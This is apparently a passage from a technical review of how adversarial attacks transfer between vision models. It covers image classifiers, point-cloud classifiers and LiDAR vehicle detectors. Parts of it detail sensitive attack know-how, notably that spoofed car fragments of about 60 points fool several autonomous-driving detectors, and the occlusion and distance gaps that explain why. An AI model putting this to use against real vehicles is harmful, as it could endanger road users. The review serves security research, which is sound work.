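An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on five networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks were three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The attacks altered 100 photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, typically by about 23 brightness levels out of 255.

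Untargeted alterations made on one network caused errors on the others in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted alterations always produced the chosen label on the network they were made for, but did so on the other networks in only 0% to 4% of cases, and making the alterations larger did not raise that rate.

Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by mapping the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The versions lay in a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The five networks' boundaries around the correctly labeled region lay close together. Far outside that region, the networks' labels differed, even among the three ResNets. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the plane, so an attack within it could not produce most target labels.

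This extends the measurement by Tramèr and colleagues, which stopped at the first change of label. Similar boundaries are enough for an error to transfer, but for a chosen label to transfer, the networks must also assign the same label to inputs beyond the boundary. One photograph can't show how general this pattern is, though the pattern is consistent with the large difference between the success rates for transferring any error and for transferring a chosen label.

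Targeted attacks transferred more often when Liu and colleagues optimised them on several networks at once. When they prepared each alteration on four of the five networks, the fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. These alterations were about a third larger, but size alone had not helped earlier. Some changes must therefore push several networks towards the same label. An attack optimised on one network usually finds changes that depend on that network's peculiarities instead.

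An injection attack on a vehicle resembles a targeted attack, because the detector has to report a car. Removal is closer to an untargeted attack. The figures above depend on the number of labels, so they don't show that injection hardly transfers. A model that picks a wrong label at random would pick the attacker's chosen label about 0.1% of the time with 1,000 labels, but half the time with three.

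*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) shows that many untargeted errors stay within a group of related classes, as when a network mistakes one breed of dog for another. This held for every model and both attacks in the study. Many errors counted as successful untargeted transfer would therefore matter little in practice. For a vehicle, mistaking a van for a car is far less serious than missing the van.

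### Transfer in one direction

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested six ImageNet networks on 5,000 photographs that all six classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 15 levels out of 255. They compared an attack that takes one step along the source network's gradient with one that takes five steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

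| Source and target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 to VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |

Five-step attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, nearly four times the rate in the other direction. Wu and colleagues point out that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because the similarity between two models' boundaries is the same in both directions.

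One asymmetric factor is the target's sensitivity, which also appears in the formula of Demontis and colleagues. Another is how well the source's gradient represents changes that matter to other networks. Wu and colleagues found that a network is a worse source when its loss varies erratically under small changes to the picture. Its gradient then reflects local irregularities that the target probably lacks. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered versions of the picture smoothed out these irregularities and made the attacks transfer better.

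The results for VGG-13 fit this explanation. The extra steps adapt an alteration more closely to the source network, which greatly raised the success rate against VGG-16, a network of the same family. The same steps lowered the success rate against DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, presumably because the refined alterations exploited details that only the VGG networks share.

Attacks do not always transfer better between models of the same family, so a shared family is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. Attacks built on ResNet-18 succeeded more often on VGG-13 (58.0%) than on ResNet-101 (43.4%), and Liu and colleagues had also found no consistent advantage within the ResNet family.

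Attacks built on smaller networks often transferred better. On handwritten digits, attacks from a linear classifier fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% in reverse. Wu and colleagues say they cannot fully explain this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports the related finding that transfer decreased when networks were larger or were trained against stronger attacks.

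An attack can work better on the target than on the source. *Almost for Free* (2026) uses image filters, which recalculate each pixel from its neighbours, instead of computing a separate alteration for each picture. The researchers optimised one filter for each of three networks, ResNet, VGG and Inception. The filter for Inception succeeded almost three times as often on ResNet as on Inception. In such a case, the success rate on ResNet mostly reflects how easily filters fool ResNet, and is little evidence of what the two networks have in common.

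*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents an attack on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and supplies the image encoder for many other systems. The attack produces a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that can be added to any picture. The paper reports that this pattern transfers across data, domains, models and tasks, which it calls "super transferability". Zhang and colleagues' survey treats success on new models and success on new images as separate kinds of generalisation, and this attack is designed to achieve both.

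A pattern that works on many different pictures can't depend on the details of any one of them, so it must affect something the encoders have in common. This is evidence for the third premise, that models rely on similar cues. It is weaker evidence that independently built models share a weakness, because developers often reuse CLIP encoders in larger systems. An attack that appears to transfer to a new task may then be acting on nearly the same encoder.

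Szegedy, Liu, Wu and their colleagues measured these percentages on networks designed between about 2012 and 2017. The results show that attacks transfer between models at uneven rates, but they are not estimates for current models.

### Pictures that resemble no object

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images by evolutionary search, without starting from photographs. The search repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the images that a network assigns to each class with the highest confidence. One version of the search altered individual pixels and produced images that look like television static. The other built images from symmetric, repeating patterns.

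Within 50 rounds of the search, a digit network gave at least 99.99% confidence to static that people could not recognise as any digit. Static worked much less well on AlexNet, an ImageNet network, where median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% on the same network after 5,000 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues then showed the patterned pictures to a second network and counted how often it gave the same label as the first.

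| Pair of networks | Same label |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, same architecture, different starting weights | 64.4% |
| Digits, same architecture, different starting weights | 46.0% |
| ImageNet, made on GoogLeNet, shown to AlexNet | 20.7% |
| ImageNet, made on AlexNet, shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

With 1,000 equally common labels, two unrelated networks would agree on about 0.1% of the pictures. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agree about 200 times as often, but disagree on about four pictures in five. For digits, chance agreement is 10%, so the 46.0% is less impressive than it looks next to the ImageNet figures.

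When the two ImageNet networks with the same architecture gave a picture the same label, the network for which the search had made the picture was more confident 96.6% of the time. Only 6.1% of the pictures got the same label from both networks with at least 99% confidence from each. In a detector, such a drop in confidence could push a false box below the threshold, and the attack would then not transfer even if the target's best guess were the same.

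The pictures suggest why the labels carried over. The "starfish" picture has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" picture has red stitching on white. Many pictures repeat a pattern, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little. They concluded that the networks had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure should be less confident when a picture contains far too many copies of one part.

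In the terms used for spoofing, these pictures are closer to impossible combinations than to purely unfamiliar inputs, because their parts occur in training but not in this arrangement. Static, which has no familiar parts, was much less successful on ImageNet, just as random point patterns had failed against Apollo. The experiment therefore supports only the version of the argument that includes a shared positive cue.

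The researchers also tried to fill the gap in the training data by retraining networks with the fooling pictures as an extra class. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 patterned pictures from an unrelated website to the extra class, so it had learned something general about such patterns. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, and the search kept finding new pictures that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

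### Photographs selected because a network fails

Natural photographs can also be unfamiliar to a classifier. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs of objects from ordinary ImageNet classes, selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the same collection, reports that people find the pictures simple. Nobody optimised the pictures, so another network's failure on them cannot come from a pattern fitted to ResNet-50's parameters.

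A ResNet-50 trained from scratch and not used to select the photographs classified 2.17% of them correctly. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of an ImageNet classifier got about 76% of standard pictures right. If the errors used to select the photographs had been accidents of particular training runs, a new copy should have scored near that level on them. Almost all the errors were common to networks with this architecture and training set.

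Both works report that the failures also carried over to classifiers that were not used to select the pictures, and they interpret this as evidence of shared weaknesses. One suggested reason is that the collection leaves out pictures that a network can classify using a simple but unreliable cue, such as a typical background. Networks that rely on the same cue would all lose it. Training on pictures with altered textures, which helps networks withstand several kinds of artificial image damage, raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

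Choosing pictures because one model fails on them inflates the rate of shared failures, since such a set will contain more than its share of pictures that are hard for every model. ImageNet-A shows that many shared failures exist, but not how often two networks would both fail on unfamiliar pictures in general. Measuring that requires test pictures chosen without reference to either network.

### Do networks fail on the same pictures?

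Geirhos and colleagues met this condition when they tested sixteen networks on altered pictures. Each network classified 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They measured error consistency, κ, which is zero when errors are unrelated and one when outcomes are identical.

The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different families on the line drawings. The similarity extended to CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711. The average κ between human observers was 0.331, and between ResNet-50 and the humans it was only 0.068.

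At these values of κ, two networks fail on the same silhouettes much more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. The sixteen networks classified an average of 54% of the silhouettes correctly. Two networks with that accuracy and unrelated errors would both fail on 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the silhouettes. If their κ were 0.7, an assumed value close to those above, they would both fail on about 39%. An attacker who chose silhouettes that fool the first network would then fool the second about 84% of the time, instead of 46%.

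The networks' shared reliance on texture is an obvious explanation for the high κ on images whose shape and texture conflict. Geirhos, Wichmann and colleagues found in an earlier paper that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, so they will tend to be wrong together when the texture suggests the wrong object. Line drawings contain hardly any texture, so the high κ there needs a different explanation. Perhaps the networks rely on the same remaining details.

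Geirhos and colleagues also cite work, however, that found very similar errors among networks on the ordinary ImageNet test set. If networks already make the same errors on familiar pictures, then some of the errors they share on line drawings come from what they have learned in common, and a gap in the training data is not needed to explain them.

### Unfamiliar pictures against optimised changes

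The experiments above used different networks and counted different outcomes, so they do not show directly which kind of input produces more shared error. Comparing κ does not show this either, because optimised attacks nearly always fool the network they were built on. The closest comparison is between results that count the same kind of error.

| Input | Pair of ImageNet networks | Outcome counted | Rate |
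|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted alterations (Liu and colleagues) | different families | chosen label | 0–2% |
| Fooling pictures (Nguyen and colleagues) | different families | same label as source | 17–21% |
| Untargeted alterations (Liu and colleagues) | all pairs | any wrong label | 61–95% |
| Selected photographs (*Natural Adversarial Examples*) | same architecture | any wrong label | 98% |

Fooling pictures carried a particular wrong label over to a second network about ten times as often as targeted alterations did. One likely reason is that an altered photograph still shows the original object, which the alteration has to outweigh on the second network too. A fooling picture has no competing object and contains visible features of the class, whereas an alteration may rely on details peculiar to the network it was prepared on. When any wrong label counts, the difference is small and may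 be due to the selection of photographs and the common architecture.

Unfamiliar pictures therefore probably produce more agreement between models on a specific false label, provided they contain cues for it. This modestly favours attacks that imitate part of a car over attacks that optimise points against one detector. Results for static on ImageNet were weak, so the evidence from images does not support the broader claim that less familiar inputs transfer better.

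### The part played by common training data

All sixteen networks in the study by Geirhos and colleagues learned from ImageNet, as did both networks in each ImageNet pair that Nguyen and colleagues tested. High agreement in these studies could come from the shared training set, the task, or similarities in design. Nguyen and colleagues' results show that a shared training set is not enough for high agreement, since agreement on the label fell from 64.4% to about 19% when the second network had the same training data but a different architecture.

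Models also do not need to share training pictures for attacks to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, although less well. Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and models they did not know, with pictures altered to receive a chosen label. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the pictures prepared on VGG-16 and 76% of those prepared on four networks. It returned labels close to the chosen one for 2% and 18%, respectively. These rates are approximate because the service did not use ImageNet's categories and the researchers had to judge the labels by eye.

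*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used ImageNet networks to prepare alterations against classifiers trained for other tasks. Each pixel could change by at most 10 levels out of 255. After an attack prepared on four networks, a CIFAR-10 classifier got 55.0% of its pictures right. Ilyas and colleagues' network reached 95.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the attack probably lowered accuracy by about 40 points. A classifier for photographs of house numbers still got 85.9% right, so its accuracy fell by at most 14.1 points.

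None of these classifiers would normally encounter such alterations in training, yet the damage was much greater on photographs of animals and vehicles, which resemble ImageNet's subjects, than on house numbers. This would be expected if attacks transfer through features that the source and target tasks share. LiDAR detectors for road vehicles all detect the same few kinds of object, which should favour transfer between them even when their makers recorded different roads.

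## Experiments on point clouds altered by optimisation

Attacks may transfer between image networks partly because these networks all receive the same grid of pixels. Models for point clouds, however, group the points in very different ways. Most tests of transfer on point clouds use classifiers that label a single object, such as a chair or an aeroplane, from about 1,024 points on its surface. The attacks shift these points until one classifier gives a wrong label. These attacks are more like slight alterations to a picture than a false car made of 60 laser points, but they show how much transfer depends on a 3D model's design.

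### How different designs process the same points

PointNet runs the same small network on every point separately, which turns each point into a list of numbers. For each position j in the list, it keeps only the largest value that any point produces:

g_j = max over i of h_j(p_i)

For each feature, PointNet keeps only the highest value that any point gives. Suppose a point on a wingtip gives 0.9 for one feature and the next highest value is 0.6. Moving another point does not change the feature as long as that point's value stays below 0.9. Moving the wingtip point so that its value falls to 0.3 lowers the feature to 0.6. PointNet's label therefore depends on a limited set of points, and the gradient is zero for any point that supplies no maximum.

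DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the point and its differences from those neighbours. Shifting one point alters all its links and may change which points count as neighbours. A point that has no effect on PointNet's output can therefore affect DGCNN's. If a whole patch of points moves together, the differences within the patch stay the same, but PointNet's value for each point may change.

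For each point, transformer models such as PCT compute a weighted combination of the features of all points in the cloud, with larger weights for those the model scores as more closely related. A shifted point is one term among many in this combination, although it can also change the weights.

An attack that follows PointNet's gradient moves the points that supply PointNet's maxima, in the directions that change those maxima. DGCNN may barely respond to these shifts. If so, the angle between the two models' gradients in Demontis and colleagues' formula would be large, and the attack would do little damage to DGCNN.

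### What the attacks change

The early method 3D-Adv adjusts the coordinates of individual points. AdvPC also moves points but adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into a short code and rebuilds it. The altered cloud must fool the source classifier both before and after rebuilding, which discourages changes too fine for the code to preserve. PF-Attack splits the perturbation into random parts and optimises them together with the whole, so success depends less on one exact combination of shifts.

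Other methods change a description of the object's shape, which in turn changes the points. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) represents an object as a thick skeleton of 128 spheres that fill its interior. Its attack, MAT-Adv, alters the spheres and then places new points on them. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encloses the object in a coarse mesh and bends the mesh, which bends the object smoothly.

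*TOPO-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that targets a shape's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and cavities. The attack joins nearby points, records the scales at which these features appear and disappear, and rewards changes to that record. It mostly altered the cavities. Topology's role in the attack's success is unclear, because a version without the topological and geometric terms still fooled PointNet 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the full method.

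### Measured transfer between PointNet and DGCNN

Nampoothiry and colleagues compared these methods on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes. The budget ε, which limits how far a point may move, was 0.18. They counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

| Attack | DGCNN to PointNet | PointNet to DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| AdvPC | 19.6% | 22.4% |
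| PF-Attack | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| Topo-ADV | 21.2% | 22.9% |

3D-Adv succeeds essentially every time on the classifier for which it was prepared, but more than nine in ten of its altered clouds fail on the other classifier. The better methods still fail there about three times in four. Liu and colleagues found transfer rates of 61% to 95% for untargeted attacks between ImageNet networks, although a budget for moving points is not directly comparable with one for changing pixels.

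The differences among the last three rows are too small to rank the methods. Nampoothiry and colleagues measured only Topo-ADV and took the other figures from the paper that introduced PF-Attack. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows the PF-Attack paper's protocol, which uses 25 objects from each of ten classes. With 250 objects, a rate of 21% has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. The limits on movement also differ. Pang and colleagues limit the change in each coordinate to 0.18, which lets a point move up to 0.31 (√3 × 0.18), while Nampoothiry and colleagues limit the total distance to 0.18.

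Published transfer rates for 3D-Adv vary by more than a factor of ten, even for the same two classifiers.

| Source of the figure | Objects and budget | PointNet to DGCNN | DGCNN to PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nampoothiry and colleagues | ModelNet40, 0.18 | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, medial axis | ShapeNet Part, 0.18 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Tang and colleagues, medial axis | ModelNet10, 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
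| Tang and colleagues, cage | ModelNet40, no common budget | 16.9% | 24.0% |

Across all pairs of classifiers in the medial-axis tests, 3D-Adv transferred 0.7% to 3.1% of the time at the 0.18 budget. ShapeNet Part and ModelNet10 have only 16 and 10 classes, so a shifted object has fewer wrong labels close to its own. These tests also counted only objects that the target had classified correctly before the attack. If a test includes objects that the target already misclassified, those errors can make up much of a transfer rate as low as 9%.

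The budget explains the higher figures in the cage paper, which tuned every attack for maximum success on the source model. But a larger budget does not help an attack that does not use it. When the budget rose from 0.18 to 0.45 in the medial-axis tests on ShapeNet Part, 3D-Adv's success rate in transferring from PointNet to PointConv, another classifier, fell from 1.1% to 0.2%, while MAT-Adv's rose from 20.0% to 40.8%.

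Reported results differ even when the dataset and budget are the same. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, but gives 1.4% from PointNet to DGCNN and 3.6% in the other direction. The remaining difference may come from the choice of test objects, the counting rule or the implementation. However, its figures for AdvPC and PF-Attack between these two classifiers match the earlier ones to the decimal. Both sets probably come from the same original measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

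### Weak targets and noisy scans

Transfer depends on the target model as much as on the attack. In the medial-axis tests, AdvPC clouds prepared on DGCNN fooled the transformer PCT 12.5% of the time and Mamba3D, a newer type of network, 52.2% of the time. The other attacks tested also worked far better on Mamba3D than on PCT. This pattern suggests that Mamba3D is sensitive to many kinds of change, which could explain the higher success rate without any special similarity to DGCNN.

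Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other, even between networks with a shared design principle. PointNet++ applies PointNet's method to small regions and then combines the results. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, point clouds generated by PF-Attack using PointNet fooled one version of PointNet++ 61.5% of the time, but those generated using PointNet++ fooled PointNet only 13.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry between image networks.

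Transfer rates are also higher on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scans of real objects with noise, background clutter and missing parts. MAT-Adv's transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN was 29.0% on ShapeNet Part and 44.9% on ScanObjectNN. Pang and colleagues and the medial-axis paper attribute the increase to weaker classifiers, which have less margin for error on such data, rather than to stronger attacks. LiDAR returns are also noisy and incomplete, so the low rates on clean computer-generated shapes may understate transfer on the road. But if weaker classifiers explain the increase, almost any disturbance would cause some of the extra errors.

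Randomly deleting points shows how much this background error can matter. In the compact-subspace paper, 3D-Adv clouds made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 1.4% of the time, but 11.9% of the time after a defence randomly removed some of their points. The deletion is very unlikely to have improved the attack. More likely, DGCNN misclassifies some objects with missing points even without an attack.

Deletion has the opposite effect on the source model. At the 0.45 budget on ShapeNet Part, 3D-Adv and MAT-Adv both had a 100% success rate against PointNet itself. After 500 points were removed at random, 3D-Adv's rate fell to 6.3%, while MAT-Adv's fell only to 90.4%. An alteration that depends on exactly which points remain is unlikely to work on a model that groups those points differently.

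### Shared parts and shared directions

Pang and colleagues argue that classifiers with different designs rely on the same parts of an object. For each of several models, they marked the 200 points with the most influence on the label. On an aeroplane, these points clustered on the nose, wings and tail in every model. Two random sets of 200 points out of 1,024 would share about 39, so an overlap well above that between models would strengthen the visual evidence.

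Their attack, CFG, includes a term that concentrates on disrupting the internal features that matter most to the source model's decision. Adding this term raised the rate at which clouds prepared on PointNet fooled DGCNN from 2.4% to 39.3%. Disrupting features in an early layer of DGCNN transferred best, and the researchers suggest that later layers are more specific to one model. These results support the third premise of the argument from gaps, that models use similar cues, and they locate those cues in ordinary parts of familiar objects.

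The compact-subspace paper claims that transferable changes lie along a few directions that different models share. Its attack, CoSA, compresses a point cloud into 384 numbers and represents it as a mixture of five typical shapes from the object's class. It then alters these shapes along three directions in the compressed space. Raising the number of directions from one to three improved transfer, but adding more brought little or no further gain.

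At the 0.18 budget on ModelNet40, CoSA transferred in 33% to 74% of cases across the twelve pairings of PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba, averaging 51%. Point clouds optimised against PointNet fooled DGCNN 55.1% of the time and PCT 48.8%.

Removing parts of the method shows which of them matters.

| Restriction on the change | PointNet to DGCNN |
|---|---|
| Neither | 27.4% |
| Few directions only | 32.2% |
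| Typical shapes only | 52.3% |
| Both | 55.1% |

The typical shapes account for most of the gain. Restricting the number of directions adds 4.8 percentage points without the typical shapes and 2.8 with them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that plausible changes to an object's overall shape transfer more strongly than it supports the claim that models share three particular directions. Tang and colleagues inferred shared directions from success rates, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tested directions one by one on two models.

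All these attacks obey the same limit on the size of the change, but their average changes differ greatly, which is a further complication. The next table lists each attack's average change, as a multiple of 3D-Adv's, alongside its transfer rate in the compact-subspace paper.

| Attack made on PointNet | Average change | Success on DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1 | 1.4% |
| AdvPC | 9 | 22.4% |
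| PF-Attack | 26 | 24.8% |
| CoSA | 25 | 55.1% |
| CFG | 34 | 39.3% |

Much of the advantage over 3D-Adv may come from moving the points further, just as Szegedy and colleagues' alterations transferred far better once enlarged. But the size of the change can't explain the whole pattern, because CoSA succeeds more than twice as often as PF-Attack with a change of nearly the same size, and more often than CFG with a smaller one.

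Errors caused by rebuilding a cloud from a compressed description, without any attack, explain little of MAT-Adv's transfer. In the medial-axis paper's test of its own method, four classifiers correctly labelled at least 96.9% of the rebuilt ShapeNet Part objects, compared with at least 98.6% of the originals.

### Optimised objects on a car's roof

An attacker can also build a real object, which a LiDAR measures accurately. Tu, Ren and colleagues showed in 2020 that an object on a car's roof can hide the car from LiDAR detectors. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues re-ran this method in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) and developed their own version, which reshapes a roughly spherical object to make a detector fail. They tested five detectors trained on KITTI, the road recordings that Sun and colleagues also used.

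Their success rate is the relative fall in average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy, not the share of cars that disappear. For example, a fall from 77.6% to 43.2% is a success rate of 44%. A detection had to overlap closely with the true box, so a box of the wrong height could count as an error even if the detector had found the car. When the researchers compared boxes only from above, which ignores height, the rate for PointPillars was 24% instead of 44%. Much of the damage is therefore probably misplaced or misshapen boxes.

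The most useful control was a plain, unoptimised sphere on the roof. The table gives the fall in average precision for full 3D boxes. For objects optimised against the target model, it shows the result for the more damaging of the two versions in the researchers' main comparison. Other versions they tried lowered average precision by at most about two percentage points more. For transferred objects, it shows the largest fall they measured.

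| Target | Plain sphere | Made on the target | Made on PointRCNN | Made on Voxel R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 24.6% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | – | 15.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 16.4% | – |

The objects made on Voxel R-CNN did about as much damage to other detectors as the sphere, so they seem to transfer moderately well only if the first column is ignored. Those made on PointRCNN clearly did more damage, and even outperformed the objects optimised directly on PointPillars and SECOND. PointRCNN works on individual points and the other two do not, so a difference in representation does not rule out transfer.

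When Cheng and colleagues compared boxes as seen from above, objects with a larger area in that view consistently transferred better. Some of the transfer may therefore come from the object's bulk rather than from details of its shape, because a bulky load on a roof changes the car's outline for any detector.

The researchers next moved the objects they had optimised on KITTI into CARLA, a driving simulator, without changing the detector. For three of the five detectors, the optimised objects lowered average precision no more than the sphere did, which was by 32% to 47%. PointRCNN was an exception, as its average precision fell by 48% with the sphere and by 62% with the best optimised object. In a simulated scene where a car cuts in ahead, PointPillars' average precision was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the best optimised object. The effect of the object's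 shape thus depends on the detector and the scene.

For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of the objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They describe the attack as successful but give no success rate, and they left physical tests out of their standard protocol because of the cost and the lack of a common set-up. The cage paper also tested printed and rescanned copies of some of its altered objects, and a few still fooled PointNet, the model they were made to fool. Both tests show that an optimised shape can still fool a model after being printed and scanned, but they do not measure how often this happens or whether the printed objects also fool other models.

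The object made using Voxel R-CNN directly tests the argument from gaps. It was as new to PointRCNN as to Voxel R-CNN, and both detectors had been trained on KITTI. It lowered Voxel R-CNN's average precision by 30%, against 11% for a sphere, but lowered PointRCNN's hardly more than a sphere would have. 3D-Adv's clouds are also absent from the training data of both PointNet and DGCNN, yet they fool one almost always and the other rarely. In both cases the argument's first two premises hold and the attack still fails to transfer, so an input's novelty is not enough to make models fail together. The models must also rely on a common cue that the attack disturbs, and changes to an object's overall shape seem to disturb such cues more often than finely tuned shifts of single points do.

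## Fake and erased objects tested on LiDAR detectors

In whole road scenes, overall shape also transfers better than finely tuned points. None of the 20 sets of false points that Sun and colleagues optimised against Apollo fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, while their sparse car shapes usually fooled all three detectors. With only 20 sets, the true transfer rate of the optimised points could be as high as about 14%, which is still far below the car shapes' success rate of 80% or more.

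### Why the optimised points did not transfer

Cao and colleagues developed the optimisation for an earlier version of Apollo. It takes a recorded pattern of spoofed points and adjusts its position and height to raise Apollo's scores for the grid cells at the chosen spot. It does not optimise for resemblance to a real car. The optimisation also needs a formula for how extra points change the numbers in each of Apollo's cells. Sun and colleagues point out that PointPillars would need a different formula, and that it is unclear whether one exists in a form an optimiser can use.

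Apollo may also be a poor source model. Cao and colleagues found that its loss varied erratically when they changed a pattern slightly and stayed almost flat over larger changes, so the optimiser often got stuck. Starting the optimiser from many positions more than doubled the average success rate. Wu and colleagues found that image networks with erratic losses produced attacks that transferred less well. A pattern that succeeds because of an irregularity in Apollo's loss probably won't succeed on a detector whose loss has different irregularities.

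Each optimised set of points was also fitted to a single scene, but changing the scene reduced its success less than changing the detector did. Sets of 60 points that had fooled Apollo on one point cloud still fooled it more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next 15 point clouds, which span about 1.5 seconds of driving.

Whenever Apollo accepted a false obstacle, it classified it as a vehicle, although the attack was optimised only to produce an obstacle of some kind. The points may have matched features that Apollo had learned to associate with vehicles, or Apollo may tend to label anything solid on the road ahead as a vehicle. In Apollo's simulator, which replays recorded data and doesn't model the physics of braking, the false vehicle made the car's planned speed fall from 43 km/h to zero within a second.

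Apollo differs from the other two detectors in both training data and architecture. The car shapes succeeded on it anyway, but the failed transfer doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Real cars moved to an open spot

Sun and colleagues found the weakness behind these shapes with two experiments on KITTI recordings. In the first, the test with 100 partly hidden cars, all three detectors still reported every car after the move, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases.

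The second experiment used the same procedure on 100 cars more than 30 metres away. The detectors again reported every moved car, and their confidence changed by less than 7.5% in 99.5% of cases.

The two experiments break different physical rules. In the first, the object that hid the rest of the car is no longer in the way. In the second, the car has too few points for its new distance. The number of beams that hit an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about 80 at 30 metres:

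2,000 × (6 / 30)² = 80

When those 80 points move to 6 metres, they keep their original spacing, which leaves wide gaps. A solid car at that distance would block the beams that pass through the gaps.

The detectors miss the first violation because they process points locally, and a hidden car may stand ten metres from the van in front of it. They miss the second because they are insensitive to position. This is normally an advantage, since it lets a detector apply what it learns from one car to cars in other places. PointRCNN refines each box in coordinates centred on the box itself, which leaves out its distance from the sensor. The version of Apollo that Sun and colleagues tested has no location among its six input features. Cao and colleagues fooled the earlier version, which did include each cell's direction and distance, though they used optimised points. Including distance in the input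 is therefore not enough to make a detector check whether the number of points is plausible for that distance.

These experiments also provide evidence of single-input transfer, which success rates alone cannot. Each moved car fooled all three detectors, so they failed on the same inputs and not just on the same type of attack. However, Sun and colleagues chose cars that the detectors could recognise in their original place, rather than a random sample of fragments, because they wanted to test whether the detectors would still find them after the move.

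### From moved cars to an attack

Sun and colleagues tested the attack by inserting fragments of cars into about 15,000 KITTI point clouds. They took 100 fragments, with up to 200 points each, from recordings of real cars and made another 100 by simulating a LiDAR scan of a computer model of a car. Success rates rose with the number of points, passing 80% at about 60 points and levelling off near 85% above 80 points. The simulated fragments worked about as well as the recorded ones, so the attack does not depend on details of particular cars in KITTI.

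The attack also tolerates changes to the fragments' shape. When the researchers randomly stretched or shrank fragments of 60 to 70 points, shifting the points by about 10 centimetres, the attack still succeeded around 70% of the time. Its success rate fell faster against PointRCNN than against the other two detectors, which suggests that PointRCNN relies on finer details of shape. By contrast, the tuned alterations of the 3D-Adv attack lost nearly all their effect on PointNet when some points were deleted at random.

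Sun and colleagues also produced two fragments with a laser and a real LiDAR in the laboratory, then inserted the recorded points into KITTI scenes. The fragments, with 140 and 47 points, fooled Apollo in 87.7% of cases, PointPillars in 98.1% and PointRCNN in 74.9%. The test covered many scenes but only two shapes, so the detectors might rank differently with other shapes.

The attack worked equally well on two more detectors, MV3D and MVF, which combine the sensor's view with a 3D or top-down view. Sun and colleagues rebuilt both on top of PointPillars. Blocked beams are easier to recognise in the sensor's view, but features from the other view dominated the detectors' decisions. The detectors did not use this clearer evidence of the violation, as one would expect if training never rewarded them for using it.

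### Greater accuracy, more false cars

As PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training, the fragments fooled them more often. Sun and colleagues measured this on versions of each detector saved at different stages. They suggest that training makes a detector rely more on car shapes while it continues to ignore occlusion.

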